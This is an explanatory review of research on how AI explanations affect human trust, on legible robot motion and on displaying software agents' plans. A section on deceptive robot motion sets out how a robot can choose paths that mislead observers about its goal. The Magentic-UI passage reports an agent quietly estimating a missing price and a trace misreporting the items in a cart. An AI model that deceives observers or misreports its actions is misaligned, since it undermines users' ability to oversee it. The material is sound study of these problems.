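When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the differences between rows are informative. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

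Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who clicked were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly relevant. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, so fake or irrelevant sources could do harm.

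Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally, in answers to only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

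### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation that only supports an AI's answer leaves out reasons the answer might be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge answers better when they also see arguments against them.

The participants were high-school graduates, who each received eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The aim was to find people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of each person's problems correctly and half incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

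The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust |
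|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet full traces led to the same accuracy, 60.4 per cent in the paper's main results. The table above uses the figures from the paper's appendix, which differ slightly.

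People who saw traces reached that accuracy by accepting more of the right answers (higher recall), while those who saw two-sided explanations did so by rejecting more of the wrong ones. The gap between the first two columns, which determines accuracy when half the answers are wrong, was 21.0 percentage points for traces and 20.8 for two-sided explanations.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also similar, at 41.9 per cent for people with traces and 40.9 per cent for people with two-sided explanations. The percentages imply that people with traces accepted 129 answers, of which 54 were wrong, and people with two-sided explanations accepted 110, of which 45 were wrong. The shares were similar because the group with traces accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

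Two other claims in the paper conflict with its own tables. Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations reduced false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but the tables show that all four kinds of explanation did. They also write that only people who saw two-sided explanations both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. In the tables, people who saw summaries or traces also did both, although the difference on wrong answers was only 0.2 points for traces.

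The significance tests compare each of the other conditions with two-sided explanations:

- Against full traces, there was no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.933) or in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.139).
- Against one-sided arguments, people with two-sided explanations accepted significantly fewer wrong answers (p = 0.017), but accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.464).
- Against the answer alone, two-sided explanations led to significantly higher accuracy (p = 0.032). This came from a model that adjusts for differences between people and problems. The raw difference was 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

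The researchers made 15 comparisons across several outcomes and four conditions, including these three, so a p-value of 0.032 is fairly weak evidence. They did not test traces against the answer alone, so the paper doesn't establish that traces help. It also doesn't show that traces make people accept more wrong answers, since the rates in those two conditions were 54.0 and 54.2 per cent. The best-supported finding is that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when they see the cases for and against it than when they see only the case for it.

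The better format would depend on how often the system is wrong and how harmful its errors are. Suppose 90 answers in 100 are right and people accept answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would judge about 72 answers correctly with traces and about 66 with two-sided explanations. Compared with traces, two-sided explanations would prevent fewer than one wrong acceptance and cause between six and seven more wrong rejections. This trade-off could be worthwhile for a drug dose but probably not for a film recommendation. However, people might accept more answers if they knew the system was this accurate.

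### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices and then write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

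He and colleagues suspect that interactive explanations create the same illusion about AI systems, and that this illusion caused the overreliance they saw. They did not test this directly, which would have required asking people to explain the system and then rate their understanding again. They also say in their summary that chat improved understanding, but they found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats in how well people felt they understood the system.

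People who used the language-model chat did significantly worse on a more objective test, which compared the three features they named as most important with a ranking by Shapley values. That ranking has faults, but the result suggests that a more fluent conversation can leave people knowing less about the model.

Kim and colleagues also found that explanations made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta's answer was right and came without sources, an explanation reduced the share of people likely to ask one from 71.4 to 28.2 per cent. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65.3 to 27.6 per cent. People were about equally satisfied with right and wrong answers, though they had much more reason to keep asking when the answer was wrong.

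Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 56.5 per cent of the full traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers as right, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6 per cent of the answers, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct. Feeling helped was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, but people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already spotted a mistake in it.

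An explanation can influence people even when it contains almost no information. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, adding "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as giving a real reason, and much better than giving none. When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. Kim and colleagues cite later work in which meaningless explanations increased people's trust in AI systems. The photocopier result suggests that people may look harder at a reason when more is at stake, although the experiment concerned a favour between strangers.

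Explanations can also cause harm that measures of reliance don't detect. Spitzer and colleagues had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with no help, AI advice alone, or advice with correct or incorrect explanations. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people were worse at classifying buildings without help later. A person who accepts correct advice counts as relying appropriately, even if the explanation has taught them to look at the wrong feature.

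### Can users verify the answer?

Fok and Weld offer a general account of these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, anyone can check a suggested path through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit. A list of the features that influenced a prediction usually doesn't let people check whether the prediction is correct.

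Their account fits the loan and student experiments well. Knowing that a model gave weight to a student's absences doesn't tell people whether that student will pass, so the explanation could persuade them but gave them little to check. The account also fits the results for Theta's sources and contradictions, which gave people something to compare the answer with. But most participants never opened a source. Even if an explanation has to be checkable to be useful, people also need a reason to check it.

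The effect of explanations also depends on users' ability. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they could solve each problem themselves. Among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, accuracy was 47.4 per cent with the answer alone and 64.0 per cent with two-sided explanations. People who already knew how to solve a problem were most accurate with the answer alone (80.0 per cent), presumably because they could check it without help. This is what Fok and Weld would predict.

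But people who said they could not solve the problem at all also did better with explanations. Their accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone, 56.7 per cent with two-sided explanations and 58.9 per cent with traces. They may have been able to check parts of an argument they couldn't have produced. These subgroups were small, and the researchers did not test the differences between them.

Some errors are hard to find even in a readable argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI moral judgement each, with the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. People noticed 69.0 per cent of contradictions and 66.3 per cent of invented details but only 39.4 per cent of missing steps, which are harder to notice because the reader needs some idea of what the argument should contain. People also reported an error in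 15.5 per cent of the sound arguments. A confident tone made them less likely to report errors, although it didn't significantly change how far they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system.

A stronger objection to Fok and Weld's claim is that an explanation can help users who can't verify the answer. For example, a clerk may see that the model gave most weight to an income figure that she knows is a typing error. She still can't verify whether the applicant would repay the loan, but she has good reason to ignore the recommendation. The claim covers her case if verifying an answer means finding any evidence about it, rather than establishing whether it is right or wrong, but the claim is then much less specific. A more defensible claim is that an explanation should give users evidence that differs between right and wrong answers. A persuasive paragraph doesn't do this if a model could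 write it equally well for either.

The claim also applies only to deciding whether to accept an answer. People use explanations to contest rules and to learn, even when nobody doubts the output.

Verification doesn't require a readable explanation either. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a person reading one line per second would need more than six months without sleep to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean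 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

A computer-checked proof lets mathematicians rely on a result without first following the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should and that the checking program is sound, but both take far less work than following a proof of this length. Someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true also needs an explanation. The bank clerk has no such checker, because no formal statement defines which loans a bank should make, and it takes years to find out whether an applicant repays.

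## Showing intention through movement

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor has a second or two to work out which way it will go, whereas a bank clerk can reread an explanation before deciding about a loan. The robot could announce its next move with words or lights, but people also draw conclusions from its movement, whether or not its designers planned for that.

### What it means for a machine to intend something

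People readily say that a robot "wants" to get past them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such talk because it helps people predict what things will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance uses a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.

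The third strategy, the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess player might expect a computer to leave her knight alone because capturing it would lose the computer a rook, a prediction she could not make from a circuit diagram.

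Dennett also made the stronger claim that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

One objection is that this invites people to credit a system with abilities it lacks. Dennett's own examples include a thermostat that "believes" the room is warm enough, and an electrician who told him that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground. The lightning example is unlikely to mislead many people, but someone who thinks a delivery robot wants to reach the lift may also expect it to notice that she is carrying hot coffee and keep its distance. She can't tell from the stance alone which of these predictions to trust.

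Dennett's account allows people to switch stances when one stops working. For example, they would need to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock will do when it is full of liquid helium. But a pedestrian may not discover that she predicted a robot's movement wrongly until it hits her. It therefore seems safer for designers to convey a robot's goal or next action without suggesting that it also has human concerns.

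In this narrow sense, a robot's intention can be concrete. Many robots have planning programs that take a destination as input, so researchers can check whether an observer guessed the destination correctly.

### Legibility and predictability

Suppose a robot's hand is reaching for one of two bottles that stand close together. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two inferences an observer might make. An observer who already knows which bottle the robot will take can infer how the hand will move, and the movement is predictable if it matches that expectation. An observer who does not know has to infer the bottle from the movement, which is legible if they can identify the right one quickly and confidently.

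Expected movements do not always make a robot's intention clear, though roboticists had often assumed they would. A direct reach is usually clear when there is one bottle on the table, but when there are two, it could be heading for either bottle most of the way. If the robot swings its hand out to the right, an observer can tell earlier that the target is the right-hand bottle, though an observer who already knew the target would not expect the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. Friends expect a person's diary to be written in a quick scrawl, but the person's careful handwriting is easier to read.

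### How an observer infers the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement. Each path ξ has a cost C(ξ), such as its length, and its probability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible goal G, given the path so far from the start S to the current position Q:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

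V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting there from the start, S. P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares reaching G along the path so far with reaching it by the best route from S. The observer thinks a goal is less likely if the movement so far would be a poor way of getting there.

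For example, suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and could be heading for a left goal at (−1, 3) or a right goal at (1, 3). The observer thinks both goals are equally likely and expects the robot to prefer shorter paths. The goals are equally far from the start, and the distance already travelled is the same for either goal, so the observer's prediction depends only on the remaining distance to each.

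On the straight path to the right goal, the robot passes through about (0.33, 1). From there, the right goal is 2.11 away and the left goal 2.40, so the probability of the right goal is:

exp(−2.11) / (exp(−2.11) + exp(−2.40)) ≈ 0.57

If the robot goes through (1, 1) instead, the distances are 2 and 2.83, and the probability is about 0.70. The whole route is 8 per cent longer, at 3.41 instead of 3.16. The table shows both paths, with the bent one going straight up from (1, 1).

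| Height reached | Right goal, straight path | Right goal, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The detour helps most near the beginning, when an observer still has time to react. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score therefore gives early moments more weight:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

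G* is the robot's actual goal and T is the duration of the movement. If the robot reaches the four heights at equal intervals, their weights are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The rough scores from these four moments are 0.56 for the straight path and 0.61 for the bent one.

How clear a movement is depends on its size as well as its shape. If the scene were twice as large, the probabilities at the first point would be 0.64 and 0.84, because heading for the wrong goal would waste more distance. A robot working in a small space has to exaggerate its movements more to be equally clear.

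### When exaggeration confuses people

According to this model, the robot can keep raising the probability of the right goal by swinging out further. A route through (5, 1) would raise it to 0.86 at that point, although the route is three times as long as the straight path. The length of the detour cancels out of the comparison, and the model allows for only two goals. A person watching would probably wonder whether the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

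Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's cost, C(ξ) ≤ β, and search for the most legible path within that limit. They call the permitted paths a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only for those paths.

They tested the limit with videos of a moving dot. Each of 297 people saw one of seven paths, ranging from a straight line to a very large detour, and stopped the video once they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers earned more points. Scores rose as β increased to 40 but did not improve beyond that. The researchers had predicted that scores would fall at higher values, but they did not fall significantly, even at 320.

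Many people who saw the largest detour stopped the video almost immediately, so the scores provided little information about the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path before answering. With the largest detour, they were less confident about the goal than with β at 40, and more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither goal. The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from this smaller study.

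An earlier experiment with 432 people compared a direct reach with an exaggerated one, performed by a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the exaggerated reach, scoring an average of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct one. The type of reach explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

People who knew the goal said the direct reach matched their expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Five more people were asked how HERB would reach for the bottle, and they gave five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The model's cost function is therefore a guess about what a particular observer expects, and people may expect quite different things of an unfamiliar machine.

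These people only watched videos. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also studied people working with a physical robot, and reported that predictable and legible movement improved their task performance, trust and comfort.

### Movement compared with lights and words

A robot can also state its next action directly. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Online, 210 people each watched ten video clips, about ten seconds long, of the robot turning, starting to move, passing someone or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. They chose the robot's next action from six options.

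| Signal | Example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The robot only moves along its path | about 14% |
| Body motion | Leaning to one side before a turn, or crouching to give way | about 44% |
| Lights | A light on the left or right | about 58% |
| Speech | "Turning left" | about 82% |
| Text | The same words on a display | about 88% |

Random guessing among six options would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so people learned almost nothing from the robot's ordinary movement. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. With body motion, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. A designer who measured only people's confidence would have rejected a useful signal. Differences in trust between the signals were not statistically significant.

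The advantage of words is probably smaller outside the experiment. The phrase "turning left" nearly repeated one of the answer options, and the researchers had enlarged the display to make it visible in the videos. On a real street, some people would not hear the robot over the noise, and others would not know the language. The study also did not test Dragan and Srinivasa's method, because the body motions were unoptimised gestures added to an unchanged path.

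Combining signals that agreed did not improve accuracy over speech or text alone. Body motion may therefore add little information about the next action when a robot can speak or display text where people will notice it. Motion is more useful when the robot has no display the observer can see.

### Destination or passing side?

Dragan and Srinivasa's observer wants to know where the robot will end up. A person meeting a robot in a corridor can usually see that it is going to the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared these two kinds of intention in a laboratory hallway two metres wide.

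In the first study, 45 people walked back and forth placing stickers on boards at each end, while a slow wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Every participant met the robot under five control methods. One made the robot's destination clear, one added no signal, and three showed which side it would pass on. Of these three, one picked a side at random for each encounter and kept to it. Another adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer. The third, called social momentum, reinforced whichever side the person's and robot's movements together were starting to favour.

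| What the robot showed | Rated competence (1–9) | Safe clearance settled before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, by social momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Side, adapted to the person | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Side, chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No added signal | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People also walked more smoothly, speeding up and slowing down less, when the robot showed a passing side than when it showed its destination. The two adaptive methods were less mentally and physically demanding than the destination method.

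The destination method was a weak competitor to the adaptive methods because the clearest way for a robot to show that it is going to the end of a corridor is to drive straight there. Participants complained that it took the same path as they did. The adaptive methods showed which side the robot would take, but they also moved it out of the way, so people may have liked the extra room more than the information.

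The method that chose a side at random often picked the side that people did not conventionally use, but participants still settled on a safe clearance about a second earlier than without a signal. This suggests that committing to a side early helps in itself. But the researchers calculated clearance from the movements of both parties, so clearance also improves when only the robot steps aside. Participants did not rate this method as more competent than the one without a signal.

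Participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading, and these ratings did not differ significantly between methods. The robot's destination was obvious, so the question may not have measured the intention that participants cared about.

In the second study, another 45 people listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention in the model by dividing every cost by a number λ. With λ = 2, the probability of 0.70 in the worked example falls to 0.60. The study tested only the two adaptive methods and a no-signal condition. Participants rated all three similarly, but they walked more smoothly with social momentum than with no signal.

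Observers sometimes need to know a robot's destination, and the two studies don't show otherwise. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes research on restaurant robots in which customers try to tell whether the robot is bringing food to their table. Those customers need to know the destination, while a waiter crossing the robot's path needs to know its next turn. A designer should first ask what the observer has to decide. The same applies to software agents that show their plans.

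### Displays on self-driving cars

A human driver can wave a pedestrian across the road. Designers of self-driving cars have proposed external displays to replace such gestures. Some show what the car is doing, such as "Braking", and others show an instruction for the pedestrian, such as "Walk". Many studies have found that these displays help people cross more efficiently, but most of those studies involved only one car.

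Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people cross a four-lane road without traffic lights in virtual reality, with self-driving cars in a nearer and a farther lane. When no car had a display, people waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing. When only the nearer car had one, the wait fell to 8.9 seconds if the display showed the car's status and 7.6 seconds if it gave advice. When cars in both lanes had displays, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with no displays.

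A display could also mislead people when the cars in the two lanes behaved differently. When only the farther car had a display, advice such as "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 participants (53 per cent), compared with 5 (11 per cent) for the car's status, such as "Braking". A status message describes only the car displaying it, but "Walk" sounds like a statement about the whole road, and one car's intention can't guarantee that the other lane is safe.

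Advice was sometimes less misleading than status messages. When cars in both lanes had displays, advice on the nearer car misled about 4 per cent of participants, while a message about that car's status misled about 30 per cent. The results don't support a simple rule that cars should only describe themselves. The results also suggest that designers should test displays with several cars at once, since a message that is clear on one car may be confusing or dangerous beside another car.

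Displays reduced the time between the pedestrian and the car passing the same point, even when only one lane had them, so shorter waits were not necessarily safer. All 45 participants were aged 20 to 28, and 35 worked or did research in transport, so other pedestrians might find several displays even harder to interpret.

### Movement that misleads

The mathematics of legible movement can also hide a robot's goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the same model of the observer but had the robot choose the path that minimises:

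∫ P(actual goal | path up to time t) dt

With two possible goals, this means making the wrong one look as likely as possible. In the worked example, a robot heading for the right goal could first go to (−1, 1), and an observer would then give that goal a probability of only 0.30.

The robot can also hide its goal from the observer by minimising the difference between the two goals' probabilities. If it goes straight up the middle to (0, 2) before turning right, each goal's probability stays at 0.50 until the turn, which comes more than halfway through the journey. This route is 3.41 long, the same as the legible path through (1, 1), so concealing the goal adds the same 8 per cent to the distance as revealing it early.

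Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa first asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. They exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal in 67 per cent of cases, while only about 5 per cent of the paths stayed ambiguous. Tests with other people confirmed that such exaggeration deceived observers more than ambiguity did. Exaggeration was no longer the most effective strategy when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly.

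Deceptive movement has legitimate uses, for example in a robot that plays sports. Yammanuru and colleagues consider robots with several observers, some of whom they should inform and others they should mislead. They define illegibility by replacing P in the legibility score with 1 − P, so for someone who sees the whole path:

legibility + illegibility = 1

If a friend and an opponent interpret movement the same way, a robot can make its goal clearer to one than to the other only by using differences in what they can see. For example, it can reveal its goal where only the friend is watching.

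An observer can't tell from movement alone whether the robot is showing its real goal. A path that strongly suggests the wrong goal resembles a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Researchers who know the robot's goal can use the same model to check for movement that accidentally misleads people.

Deception sometimes improved people's impressions of the robot but could also reduce their trust, especially when they thought it was intentional. Some participants explained the robot's behaviour in other ways because they did not believe a robot could deceive them on purpose. People can therefore misread a machine by attributing too little intention to it, as well as too much.

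## Showing the plans and actions of software agents

People can watch a robot move, but they can't see a software agent edit files or buy tickets unless its designers display what it is doing. The agent can, however, write out its plan before it acts so that the user can check it.

### The user's intent and the agent's intention

Ram and colleagues use "intent" to mean what must be true of the outcome for the user to have got what they wanted. The agent acts on its own intention, which can differ from the user's intent without anyone noticing.

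The mother in the earlier example wanted four museum tickets for Saturday morning, but the agent is about to buy non-refundable ones for 12:30 from a reseller. If it goes ahead without showing her a plan, she learns of the difference from the receipt. If it first shows her a plan with the time, the seller and the refund terms, she can compare that with what she wanted and stop the purchase. She can only catch differences in details that the plan mentions, so a plan that read "Buy four museum tickets for Saturday" would look fine to her.

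Part of the difference comes from what her request left open. Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap, which fit the tickets as follows:

- She may not care, for example about whether the tickets arrive by email or in an app.
- She may have an answer in mind that she didn't state, such as never buying from resellers.
- She may not have an answer yet. She might only find out whether she would accept an afternoon visit when she learns that the mornings are full.

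For the first gap, the agent needs only a sensible default that she can change. For the second, it can state its interpretation and let her correct it. For the third, it needs to offer several options, so a single plan with an "approve" button works badly.

Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 systems and found that almost none distinguished a tentative preference from a firm commitment. The mother might give up "Saturday morning" for a lower price, or it might be fixed because the children have a party at two. The systems also seldom recorded who contributed which part of an intent. If she approves the 12:30 tickets, she may later believe the time was her own idea. The review covered systems for writing, coding, design and similar creative work, not purchases, but the same gaps seem to arise there.

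### Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

A plan can also puzzle a user who shares the agent's goal, because the user is missing some facts. Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues formalised this problem in research on automated planning. They start from two models, the one the agent plans with and the user's idea of that model. Each contains the available actions, when they are possible, their effects and their costs. The best plan in the agent's model may look foolish in the user's.

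In explicable planning, the agent deals with this by changing its plan to one the user would expect, even if that plan is slightly worse than the best one, much as a robot can move predictably. If the museum charged £60 and a reseller £59, the agent could buy from the museum so that the mother wouldn't need an explanation.

In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its plan and changes the user's model instead. It looks for the smallest set of corrections E that makes the plan the best one in the user's eyes:

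min |E| such that cost(π, U + E) = min over π′ of cost(π′, U + E)

Here π is the agent's plan, U is the user's model, and π′ is any plan that achieves the goal. Every correction in E has to come from the agent's model.

Suppose the agent's goal is to buy the cheapest four tickets for Saturday. The prices are invented.

| Option | What the mother believes | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Museum, 10:00 | £60 | sold out |
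| Museum, 14:00 | £60 | sold out |
| Reseller A, 12:30 | £80 | £72 |
| Reseller B, 11:00 | £90 | £75 |

The agent plans to buy from reseller A. The mother is wrong about all four options, but she needs only two corrections to understand the plan. If she learns only that the museum's 10:00 slot is sold out, its 14:00 slot will still look cheaper to her than reseller A. Once she knows that both slots are sold out, reseller A is the cheapest option left in her model too, at £80 against £90. The smallest explanation is therefore "The museum has no tickets left for 10:00 or 14:00."

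This explanation would no longer justify the agent's choice if she later learned that reseller B charges £75. She still thinks reseller A charges £80, so choosing it would look like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a kind of explanation that no further fact from the agent's model can overturn. In this case, it adds a third correction, that reseller A charges £72.

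Neither explanation tells her that reseller B would have given her the morning visit she asked for for £3 more, which is probably what she would most like to know. The agent treated "morning" as optional, and model reconciliation justifies the resulting plan. Researchers can include the goal among the facts to be corrected, but the method still corrects the user's model using the agent's, even when the agent has misunderstood the user and its own model needs correcting.

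Language-model agents can't apply this method directly. It requires an explicit list of actions, conditions and costs that a program can compare with a second list representing what the user believes. A language model contains no such list, because what it learned about museums and resellers is spread across its weights. It can write a short reason for an unexpected plan, but that reason may not reflect how it chose the plan or be the smallest correction to the user's beliefs. Like conventional planning programs, the agent would also have to guess what the user believes, often from a one-line request.

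### What current interfaces show

Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, combines most of the current ways of showing users an agent's plans and actions. Its agent can browse the web, run code and work with files. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes an interface that first shows the user an editable, step-by-step plan. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser live and take over at any point. An action trace lists each step, with links to screenshots, and groups of steps collapse into summaries. The agent must ask for approval before taking an action that it can't reverse. When it finishes, it gives an answer and a summary of the steps that led to it.

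With these controls, the mother could restrict the plan to the museum's own site, use the booking calendar herself if the agent got stuck, and refuse the payment. But they only help if she notices a problem first.

The first of the paper's three studies tested how well people notice problems. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

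The records were also unreliable in places. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many also wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, so they would not be watching the live view.

### Letting people edit the plan

A language model's draft plan may contain mistakes, which a person might correct before the agent carries it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action during execution, and the rest could do both or neither. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct result.

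| Task | Drafted plan | Neither | Edit plan | Control actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking | correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
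| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

User involvement helped when people could fix a specific fault. In the currency task, the plan put both trades into one step, but the software carried out only one action per step, so the second trade never happened. Some participants split the step, but most did not. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who controlled its actions could catch this. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who could edit it made the results significantly worse.

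Participants also said whether they trusted each plan. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a worse one. All four groups scored about 50 per cent. Half of the drafted plans were top quality, so someone who trusted every draft would have scored the same. On the three tasks with flawed drafts, only 3 to 27 per cent of people judged the plan correctly, depending on the task and group. Editing plans increased mental demand and lowered people's confidence in the plans but did not help them tell good plans from bad ones.

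The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often today's agents write flawed plans. Some of the flaws were also unusually hard to see. The currency plan looks correct to anyone who has forgotten the rule about one action per step, which participants learned in a tutorial. Participants also could not change the plan once the agent had started.

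Of 717 tasks with a top-quality plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. Approving a good plan therefore does not ensure a correct result. For example, a traveller who approves "book a morning flight to Amsterdam" has not checked which flight the agent will choose.

### How developers oversee their agents

Programmers have used agents more intensively than most people, so their habits suggest which displays people use. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a task, drafted plans with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result.

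The users rarely watched the agent for long. Most had broken their work into small tasks that finished quickly, so they glanced at the trace or skipped it. When they suspected trouble, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Reviewing the result was the form of oversight they discussed most. They found it hard to judge code they hadn't written, and each time the agent fixed one thing, they had to recheck everything in case it had changed something else.

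To save effort, the developers relied on rules of thumb. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

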